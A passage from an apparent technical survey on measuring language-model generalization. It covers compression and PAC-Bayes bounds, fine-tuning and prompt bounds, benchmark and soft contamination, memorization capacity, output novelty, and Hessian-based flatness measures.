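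The bound has a serious weakness as a generalization measure, because its two largest terms don't depend on what a particular model has learned. These terms make up more than 90 percent of the gap in the worked example, and they depend only on the vocabulary, the bits per parameter and the ratio of parameters to tokens. Two matched-loss models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, can differ only in the small remaining terms, so their bounds will be nearly equal however differently they behave.

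### Estimating a model's information from its loss curve

Counting bits per parameter probably overstates how much information a model contains. Before training, a short program and a random seed describe the whole network, so any other information in the trained model must come from the data. Finzi and colleagues use prequential coding to estimate how much information the model gets from the data.

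Imagine a sender and a receiver who have identical copies of the untrained model. The sender encodes the first token using the model's probabilities, which takes −log p nats if the token has probability p. Both then train their copies on that token in exactly the same way and go on to the next. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model. The message is as long as the sum of the losses during training, or the area under the loss curve. Part of that length pays for the text itself. With the final model already in hand, encoding the text would take the number of tokens times the final loss. The difference is the estimate of the information in the model:

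information ≈ sum over all tokens of (loss when the model first met the token − loss of the final model on it)

Loss curves of language models roughly follow a power law: after D tokens, the reducible part of the loss is proportional to D^−β. The area between the curve and its final level, which measures the information in the model, grows in proportion to D^(1−β). With β = 0.37, the exponent is 0.63, so doubling the training text increases the information in the model by about 55 percent and reduces the information per token by more than a fifth. Finzi and colleagues used the measured loss curves of the Pythia models and found that this information grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of parameters.

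If they are right, the complexity C falls as models and training sets grow together, which tightens the bound. But at the sizes they tested, simple parameter counting still gave the lower figure. They expect the curves to cross between 20 and 30 billion parameters. The estimate is also not a strict upper limit, because there might be a shorter way to encode the text given the model, in which case the true information content would be higher. The estimate doesn't explain why loss curves have this shape. It is also the same for any two models with the same loss curve, which limits its use for comparing matched-loss models.

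*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with the number of features active in the model's internal representations, about 10,000 rather than billions. The resulting bounds on loss are 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 bits for guessing. The GPT-2 small bound is only slightly better than guessing, and both bounds are far above the measured losses of about 7 bits, so the smaller count has not yet led to tighter bounds.

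### What the token-level bounds cover

A token-level bound applies to the expected loss when the contexts stay exactly as they were in the training text and only the next token is drawn again. If the training text contains "She poured a glass of water", the bound covers the case in which the next word after "glass of" is "wine", but not a sentence that begins differently. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this still requires generalization, because many different tokens could follow most contexts and a model can't do well by remembering the one that did. That seems right, but Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from this to new sequences still needs an explanation. The document-level bound did cover new documents, so the token-level bound is tighter partly because it guarantees less.

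The guarantee also applies to an altered copy of the model. In the worked example, the smoothing parameter α is about C/(1 + C), or 0.1, so about one in ten tokens generated from that copy would be chosen uniformly from the vocabulary. Quantization can also change behaviour. Lotfi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on number sequences and found that coarser quantization made the models lose memorized random sequences much sooner than sequences with a simple rule.

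Even if future work removed all these defects and produced a bound equal to the expected loss on new text, the bound would not show how the model responds to out-of-distribution prompts, because these contribute almost nothing, or nothing, to the expected loss. The models trained on strings of a's and b's had nearly the same validation loss, so a perfect bound would have given them nearly the same value, although they responded very differently to the unusual prompts.

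### Fine-tuning

Bounds become much tighter when they cover only fine-tuning. The pretrained model can then be part of the prior, so the description of the fine-tuned model has to include only the change in weights. The bound is valid only if pretraining did not use the fine-tuning examples, which is hard to verify when those examples come from public datasets.

*Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that the generalization gap after a randomized form of LoRA fine-tuning is at most proportional to √(r/N), up to logarithmic factors, where r is the rank (the width of the thin matrices) and N is the number of examples. Doubling the rank therefore requires about twice as many examples for the same guarantee. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for one natural kind of data, so the rate cannot be improved in general.

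Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, computed bounds for models that classify the outputs of other models as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five such models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds in every case, even with 300,000 examples, because its files were 0.8 million to 28 million bits long. Their most compact method learns as few as one number per layer, so the whole change to a 32-layer model can fit into 80 bits, with 2 bits for each layer and 16 for a shared scale. This method always gave the tightest bounds, some of which were non-vacuous with only 792 examples.

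Here too, the bound is a poor guide to which model is better. On the largest dataset, the compact method's bound on the error rate was between 17 and 23 percent, depending on the model, while LoRA's was 100 percent. On test data, however, the compact method's error rate was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of complete answers, which is closer to what users care about than next-token loss. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and the model learns from the result. The model samples its answers, which adds a second source of randomness. Zhu and colleagues handle this by fixing the random numbers in advance and treating them as part of the data, so each prompt and set of random numbers leads to exactly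 one answer. They first trained a model with ordinary LoRA, then trained a much more compressible copy to imitate it.

The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, and the tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the copy's measured accuracy and above that of the base model. The guarantee holds only for prompts from the training distribution, but Zhu and colleagues can also give a bound for a new domain if they have labelled examples from it. Because those examples played no part in choosing the model, this bound has no compression penalty and is an ordinary test-set estimate.

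### Prompts and in-context learning

Developers can also adapt a model by searching for a good prompt, which raises the same problem of choosing and testing on the same examples. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible prompts of L tokens, and a uniform prior gives each a probability of 1/V^L. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, log 1/P(h) is about 216 nats, so with 100 examples the penalty on an error rate exceeds 100 percentage points and the bound is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains non-vacuous bounds by using more informative priors, which favour some prompts in advance.

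The problem is milder when the candidates form a short list. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, analyse the choice of the best of M prompts on k test examples. With 64 prompts and 64 examples, each prompt's share is 1/64, and the penalty at 95 percent confidence is

√((log 64 + log 20) / 128) ≈ 0.236

Li and Long checked this with two models that sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories. In 24,000 trials, no gap exceeded its limit. The 95th percentile of the observed gaps was about 0.07, less than a third of the limit. Li and Long attribute the small gaps to the prompts, which tended to fail on the same questions and differed in real quality, so luck had less influence on which one scored best. The formula is exact in the worst case, where all the prompts are equally good and fail independently.

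These results concern the choice of a prompt for a known task. For in-context learning, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the expected error on a new task into two parts. The first is the distance between the trained model and the best possible predictor, which the paper bounds in terms of the number and length of the pretraining prompts. The second is uncertainty that no model can remove, because the prompt contains only a few examples. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) makes a similar separation. Training on more tasks can improve the general procedure, but the model still learns about the new task only from the examples in its prompt.

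This work partly provides the bounds on in-context learning that Reizinger and colleagues called for. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound applies to a transformer with simplified, uniform attention, and the second analysis assumes that all tasks share the same structure and come from the same source. Neither gives a numerical bound for a language model trained on web text, where nobody knows the distribution of tasks.

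### Whether any bound can be tight for every model

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, show that better proofs alone cannot fix the looseness of existing bounds. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true expected loss for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that no bound computed only from the training set, the trained model and the class of possible models can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting.

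The main numerical result concerns classification and uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. If the training set has at most d/2 examples, any estimate of the error rate will be off by at least about 1/8 in a large share of cases.

A simple example shows where the 1/8 comes from. Suppose a network can fit any labelling of d images, and the training set contains half of them. One learning algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and gets every image right. Another picks at random among the labellings that fit the training set. It gets about half of the remaining images wrong, so its overall error rate is about 1/4. The training set and the resulting classifier can be the same in both cases. The safest estimate of the error rate is then 1/8, which is off by about 1/8 either way.

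Knowing the algorithm helps in bounding its error, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain families of functions well, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions. Tight bounds remain possible for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data, and a validation set avoids the problem because it provides new information. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may disagree about which published bounds the theorem covers.

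It is unclear how far the theorem applies to language models. It concerns error rates in classification, and pretraining often uses at least 20 tokens per parameter, though this ratio doesn't settle the question because a deep network's VC dimension can exceed its number of parameters. Compression bounds are still an example of what one would expect from the theorem, since they are valid for every model but tight only for models that compress well. For the ordinary GPT-2, the bound is 70.76 bits, far above the loss of 4.35. Tests on image classifiers have shown that even tight compression bounds can be fragile.

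The theorem does not rule out a useful generalization measure. A measure can fail on contrived algorithms and arbitrary labels and still be useful if it works for the models people train. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

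## What web-scale training text does to the measurement

To test a generalization measure, researchers need to know which inputs are new to the model. This is easy with an image classifier, because they have the training set and keep the test images separate from it. Language model developers, however, train on much of the public web, in several stages, and usually don't publish the data. Each of these practices makes some measures less reliable, but not all to the same degree.

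### Documents that repeat one another

Document-level bounds assume that documents are independent, but many web pages copy text from other pages. If every document in a collection appeared ten times, only a tenth of them would count as independent. The correct penalty would then be √10 (about 3.2) times the one computed from the raw document count. Token-level bounds avoid assuming that documents are independent by keeping the contexts fixed.

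Overlap with the training text distorts held-out loss less. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) found that in 8,192 held-out passages, 11.0 percent of 13-token sequences and 1.0 percent of 50-token sequences also occurred in the training text. The paper studied a lookup table of token sequences that reduces a language model's loss and should benefit from repeated text. In a model with 107 million parameters, the table lowered the loss by 0.029 nats on all passages and by 0.022 on those that shared no 13-token sequence with the training text. Most of the gain thus remained on passages without this overlap, though overlap can account for a noticeable part of a small difference in loss.

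The documents also come from more than one distribution. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the published training data of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. The model trained on 4,575 billion tokens of general text, then on 34 billion from a different mixture, and finally on 1.6 billion tokens of instructions, preferences and tasks with checkable answers. The bounds limit the expected loss on "the training distribution", but that loss depends on how much weight each stage gets.

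### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

Most developers disclose far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition, although some of the indicators had changed. Training data and computing power were among the topics companies were most secretive about. Without the training data, outsiders can't compute the generalization gap, the sharpness of the training loss or the overlap between a model's output and its corpus. They also can't check whether a test is new to the model.

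One possible workaround is to guess from the loss whether a text was in the training set, since models tend to have a lower loss on text they were trained on. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, fitted a formula to predict how well such guesses work and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that guesses about an average passage will be no better than chance for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which they say includes all contemporary models.

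Public training data make it easier to check whether a model has seen a test set, but searching trillions of tokens is still hard. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, could not establish whether their models had seen the test sets, even though one of the two model families, OLMo2, has public training data. Their indirect tests were mostly inconclusive but suggested that the models had not memorized the test sets outright.

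### Test items that occur in the corpus

Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, most directly distorts benchmark scores and test loss. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With 0 to 10 copies, the models solved almost none of the problems, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorized the solutions.

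Contamination affected the loss much sooner than the score. Schaeffer and colleagues used the uncontaminated models to extrapolate the lowest loss that unlimited computing power could reach on the MATH test, about 3.59 nats per token. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all of their models had a loss below this limit. The limit is a long extrapolation from small models, but the result shows that contamination can easily distort a test loss without visibly affecting accuracy.

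*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that keeping a test private prevents only this direct kind of exposure. The corpus may still contain the documents the test's creators used to write the questions, the outcome of an event the model is supposed to predict, or many problems built on the same template.

### Soft contamination

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of duplicates that share a test item's content but not its wording. It defines a semantic duplicate as a training example with the same algorithmic core or logical structure as a test item, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. For instance, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training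 corpus contains a function that does the same thing with different code. The paper uses the term "soft contamination" for training on such duplicates.

They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a later model from the developer of OLMo-2. The search covered a 1 percent sample of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each text into a vector, so that texts with related content had similar vectors. For each test item, a language model then judged the closest matches.

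The search found at least one semantic duplicate for 76 percent of the test problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, and for 100 percent of those in MBPP. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the search covered only 1 percent of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. However, the definition of a duplicate is broad enough to include training examples that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea. MBPP tasks are also so elementary that any large collection of code would probably contain equivalents, and practising on those would not be considered cheating for a human student.

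Developers' usual filters look for matching strings and miss most of these duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether such duplicates raise scores. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items from both halves. They used only the murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. Each benchmark had a control, a different benchmark meant to require similar abilities. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one representative type of semantic duplicate for MuSR and ZebraLogic.

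| Benchmark and training | Half with duplicates | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
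| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the held-out half by up to 22 points, while the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. Topic similarity does not explain the gain, because fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicate texts barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9 percent.

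The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and one type reduced accuracy by more than 8 points. The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the test, an error its developers have since corrected. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score on the control, a programming benchmark called HumanEval, by nearly 12 points, more than they raised the MBPP score. This gain looks like a broader improvement in programming.

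The evidence that gains fail to carry over is weak. It rests mostly on MuSR, whose control was so hard that Olmo 3 scored only slightly above random guessing (about 24 percent). A real improvement might not have shown up. The training answers also contained reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher led to larger gains. Part of the improvement on MuSR may therefore come from imitating a good way to work through a murder mystery.

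A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items, and compared them with models trained on a clean set. After ten epochs, the models trained on duplicates scored higher on the held-out items, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The number of duplicates per item was realistic, but the fine-tuning set as a whole was less so, because duplicates of this one benchmark made up 5 percent of it. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent between the fifth and tenth epochs.

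Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are confounded but not necessarily illusory. They also discuss the objection that developers may not need OOD generalization if they can include all common tasks in the training data. Doing so may be a good way to build useful models, but it makes it harder to find out how a model behaves on tasks outside that data.

### One score, three explanations

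Suppose three models each score 80 percent on a test of word problems about mixing liquids. Model A has memorized the test. Model B has trained on thousands of problems with the same template and can solve any problem that fits it. Model C has learned to turn a description into equations. Further tests can separate them, as these invented scores illustrate:

| Test | A: recall | B: narrow transfer | C: general skill |
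|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Same problems with new numbers | 10 | 79 | 79 |
| New mixing problems | 10 | 78 | 80 |
| Speed and distance problems that need the same kind of equations | 10 | 25 | 76 |

The small models trained on copies of MATH behaved like model A, and Olmo 3 behaved more like model B after training on MuSR duplicates. A generalization measure that correctly predicted the first row would give A, B and C the same value. Even a private set of new mixing problems would not distinguish B from C. Telling them apart requires a related test that is neither too easy nor too hard for the models.

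Real results are rarely this clear, because memorized information can survive a change of wording. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four plausible values to choose from. An arbitrary code determined the right value, so no model could work it out. Singh then trained two copies of each model, showing each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a chance level of 25 percent. Rewording the tasks left the gain nearly the same, and restructuring them left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

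A model can fail on a reworded question without having memorized the original. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models often answered a paraphrase correctly after failing on the original question, which memorization of the original cannot explain. A drop in accuracy after rewording is therefore better evidence of recall if answers change from right to wrong much more often than from wrong to right.

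### No clear line between familiar and unfamiliar text

Researchers have to test measures of OOD behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which are hard to identify for a model trained on the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a small model trained on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no typing errors, so stories with added errors are reliably OOD. The result may not transfer to models trained on web text, which contains many such errors.

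Another approach is to invent new tasks and check whether they appear in existing text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models tasks in invented languages, searched eight corpora for the prompts and answers, and found no direct match. Some of the invented rules produced longer stretches of ordinary text than others, so the tasks were not equally unfamiliar.

The choice of OOD test also affects the result. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The OPT model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0 percent on one dataset and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing gives 50. The researchers also tested whether the checkpoints that generalize well to one dataset generalize well to the others. They subtracted from each OOD score the score predicted by the checkpoint's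 accuracy on the original dataset. For some pairs of datasets, the remainders were positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. A measure that predicts one OOD score may therefore fail to predict another.

### Later training and closed weights

After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and to earn rewards for good answers. This training no longer favours the true probabilities of web text, so the loss on that text is no longer a good baseline for the finished model. Measures validated on pretrained models need to be validated again after this training.

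Later training can also change how contamination affects test loss. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the separate MATH training set. Test loss fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and rose for those that had seen more. But on problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. Some of the models were therefore forgetting the test while getting better at new problems, though judged by test loss alone they would have seemed to be getting worse.

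Results from reinforcement learning were even more misleading. Several studies had found that random or incorrect rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. It completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, neither model completed any. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training with freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, but the completed problems are strong evidence that the test was in Qwen's training data.

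If a developer keeps the weights closed, outsiders can't compute any measure that uses weights or internal activations. If the service returns only text, they also can't compute measures that need token probabilities, including the loss. They can sometimes prove that a model was trained on a test item by getting it to reproduce the item, but failing to do so proves little. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or details of the problem text for some tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, leading models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Much of this may be real progress, but we can't tell how much from the scores. Angulo and colleagues recommend that reports of benchmark results be allowed to list contamination as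 "unknown".

### Comparing output with the corpus

Researchers with access to the training data can check directly whether a model's output repeats it. The simplest measure is n-gram novelty, the share of n-token (or n-word) sequences in the output that do not occur in the training data. A 100-token text contains 96 five-token sequences, so if 24 of them are new, its 5-gram novelty is 25 percent.

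*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that model-generated sequences of more than six words were almost always new, and were new more often than those in human text from the test set. Three-word sequences were new in 17 to 22 percent of cases, against 31 percent for the human text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill and Elazar, 2024) found the opposite for the Pythia models, whose text was less novel than human text for sequences longer than four tokens and more novel for shorter ones. Larger models produced less novel text. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because they used different models and corpora, and a larger corpus contains more sequences.

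For each word in a text, a more recent variant finds the longest sequence starting there that also occurs in a reference corpus, then averages the lengths. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied it to five kinds of writing, from news to fiction, in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. Overlap was highest for human text, lower for pretrained models and lowest for models after post-training. Their reference corpus was only a stand-in for the models' training data. Post-training also gives models a recognizable style, which can make their wording rarer even if they handle new problems no better.

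Novelty of wording is also a poor guide to quality. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers judged about 9 percent of the expressions with the most novel wording to be creative. Because the measure compares strings, it also counts a solution learned from a semantic duplicate as new if the model words it differently.

Tracing tools also show the matching documents. Liu, Blanton and colleagues built OLMoTrace, which searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an OLMo model for exact matches with its answer. A sorted index of every position in the corpus lets the tool look up a sequence without reading the whole text. It keeps long matches that contain unusual tokens, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. In one example, the model solved a competition problem, and the line where it calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared word for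 word in the post-training data.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating such matches as causes. The model might have calculated that line without having seen it. Exact matching also misses many copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that a different quotation mark or line break is enough to hide a reprinted sentence from the kind of index OLMoTrace uses. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a program made OLMoTrace much worse than a rival method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

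### How much a model can memorize

Morris and colleagues measure memorization as the number of bits by which a trained model shortens the description of a text. To find a model's capacity, they trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and nothing learned from one helps to predict another. If a sequence can be encoded in 100 bits using the trained model's probabilities, the model has memorized 604 bits of it. As the number of sequences grew, the total number of bits memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter.

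For real text, they have to separate memorization from general knowledge of the language. They do this with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text:

memorized bits = code length under the reference model − code length under the better of the two models

If the reference model needs 120 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 90, the trained model has memorized 30 bits. If the trained model needs 130, it has memorized none. The result depends on the choice of reference model, and the calculation requires token probabilities from both models.

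The capacity estimate also depends on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 figure with an earlier estimate, based on invented facts, of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained 0.78 with random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, which is a lower bound.

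At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorized more than a tiny fraction of its corpus. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough real text, the models completed training passages only about as often as passages they had never seen, so reproducing a text doesn't prove that a model memorized it.

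However, benchmarks are so small that a model's capacity hardly limits how much of them it can memorize. The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens. At roughly 5 bits per token, storing all of it would take 7 million bits, or about 0.025 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. Capacity is also of little use for comparing models of the same size and architecture, because it limits how much they can store but doesn't determine what they have stored.

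## Measures computed from weights and internal activations

Measures computed from the trained weights, or from the activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output), can detect differences between models that don't show in their outputs. The toy network that multiplies its input by u and then by v is a convenient test case, because its two versions, with u = v = 1 and with u = 10, v = 0.1, give the same outputs but respond differently to fine-tuning.

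### Flatness

Flatness is how little the loss rises when the weights are perturbed, and sharpness is its opposite. One measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. The trace is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal, one for each weight. Suppose the toy network should return its input unchanged and its loss is ½(uv − 1)². Both versions have a loss of zero, but the trace, u² + v², is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second.

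Random perturbation gives nearly the same information without any derivatives. We add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, compute the loss again, and average the increase over many draws. Near a minimum,

average increase in loss ≈ ½σ² × Hessian trace

With σ = 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.0001 for the first version and 0.005 for the second.

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) instead defines sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most. A model can have high curvature in one direction and still have a small Hessian trace, so the two definitions may rank models differently.

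A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting the outcome of a fine-tuning run from a short trial, uses random perturbation on the grounds that estimates of the Hessian's trace are unstable and take too much computation for large models. When a model's probabilities are close to the true ones, we can estimate the trace with less computation. We sample a next token from the model's predictions, compute the gradient of that token's log probability, and square the gradient's length. At saturation, where the model's probabilities match the true ones, the average of these squares equals the Hessian trace. Far from saturation, the average is still the trace of the Fisher information, but it may differ from the Hessian trace.

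### Flatness among models with equal loss

In 2022, Liu and colleagues introduced flatness into the study of language models with matched loss. They produced such models by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, by enlarging the model, and by changing the training algorithm. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the models' frozen representations. On text from an artificial grammar, the probe had to identify the grammatical category of a given stretch.

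In all three comparisons, accuracy was higher when the Hessian trace was lower. With continued training, the trace fell while accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the artificial grammar and 4.0 points on a second kind of artificial text. As the models grew, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 percent. In the third comparison, Liu and colleagues trained one model normally and another with an added objective that made its representations less useful for the later task. Both models had a loss of 3.20 nats, but the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7 percent, while the other had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2 percent.

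The Hessian traces of a small and a large model are hard to compare because they are sums over different numbers of weights. Liu and colleagues therefore embedded the small transformer in a larger one that computes the same function. For example, a network with a single hidden unit that multiplies a positive input by w and then by a can be widened by replacing the unit with two copies whose weights are w/√2 and a/√2. Each copy contributes half the original output, so the total is unchanged. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so in this case the Hessian trace does too. In a transformer, extra layers can be filled with zeros without changing the signal, and the trace stays the same for most of the weights.

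The embedding also suggests why larger models may be flatter. A large architecture can represent everything a small one can, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the small one's.

Liu and colleagues attribute the effect of longer training to the randomness of text. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities gets a nonzero gradient from each batch, because the tokens that follow vary. The weights therefore keep jittering around the set of equally good solutions. Liu and colleagues prove that this jitter slowly moves the weights towards solutions with a smaller Hessian trace. The proof assumes plain stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate and a smooth, connected set of solutions. Developers normally use more elaborate optimizers, and no one knows whether the solutions of a real model form such a set.

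A second theorem bears most directly on behaviour that the loss does not determine. It is about a one-layer transformer that fills in a hidden bracket in strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. One solution counts the brackets with two neurons, while many others combine a large number of random neurons that happen to give the right answers. All have zero loss, but the counting solution is the flattest. If we keep its internal weights and refit only the output weights on n random strings, most of which have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, it computes the surplus correctly on all such strings with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The flattest solution therefore provably carries over, after this refitting, to strings outside the training distribution. The proof depends on details of this small network, and the experiments used masked models and artificial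 text, so neither establishes what happens in models trained on web text.

### The same function can look sharp or flat

The toy network also illustrates the best-known objection to flatness. Its two versions compute the same function, so they behave identically on every input, seen or unseen. A measure that scores one at 2 and the other at 100 can't reliably predict that behaviour. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) cites a 2017 paper by Laurent Dinh and colleagues that constructed equivalent networks with very different sharpness.

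How much this objection matters depends on what the measure is meant to predict. For behaviour on new inputs, it rules out the plain trace as a general measure. For the response to fine-tuning, the difference between 2 and 100 is correct, because u² + v² also determines how much a small gradient step changes the output. The right measure for fine-tuning also depends on the optimizer. Adam, the basis of the most common optimizers for language models, begins by moving every weight by about the same amount. The change in the output is then proportional to u + v, so the second network's output changes only about five times as much as the first's.

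One reply to the objection is to scale the perturbation to the size of each weight, for example by changing every weight by about 1 percent. In the toy network, a 1 percent change in u or v changes the output by 1 percent in both versions, so this measure, called adaptive sharpness, is the same for both. However, Zhang and colleagues report that earlier tests on larger image models found little or no correlation between adaptive sharpness and generalization.

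Their own proposal ignores the overall size of the Hessian's eigenvalues and measures how unevenly they are distributed. For one layer of the network, they divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Rényi sharpness is then the negative of the Rényi entropy of these shares:

Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α

The order α determines how much weight the largest shares of the trace get. Suppose one layer has eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Both layers have a trace of 4. With α = 0.5, the Rényi sharpness is −1.39 for the first and −0.72 for the second, so the second counts as sharper. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 changes neither value, so rescaling one layer and compensating in another doesn't affect the measure in networks with suitable activation functions. However, a layer with very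 large curvature also counts as perfectly flat if the curvature is equal in every direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on image classifiers trained with different learning rates, optimizers and regularization. Its rank correlation with the generalization gap was higher than that of the other sharpness measures. They reported the value of α that gave the highest correlation, which favours the measure, although they also tuned a parameter for two of the other measures. Their rule for choosing α in advance from the shape of the spectrum picked the better range in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. None of these tests involved language models, and the target was the generalization gap, which is close to zero for most language models.

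### Fine-tuning after very long pretraining

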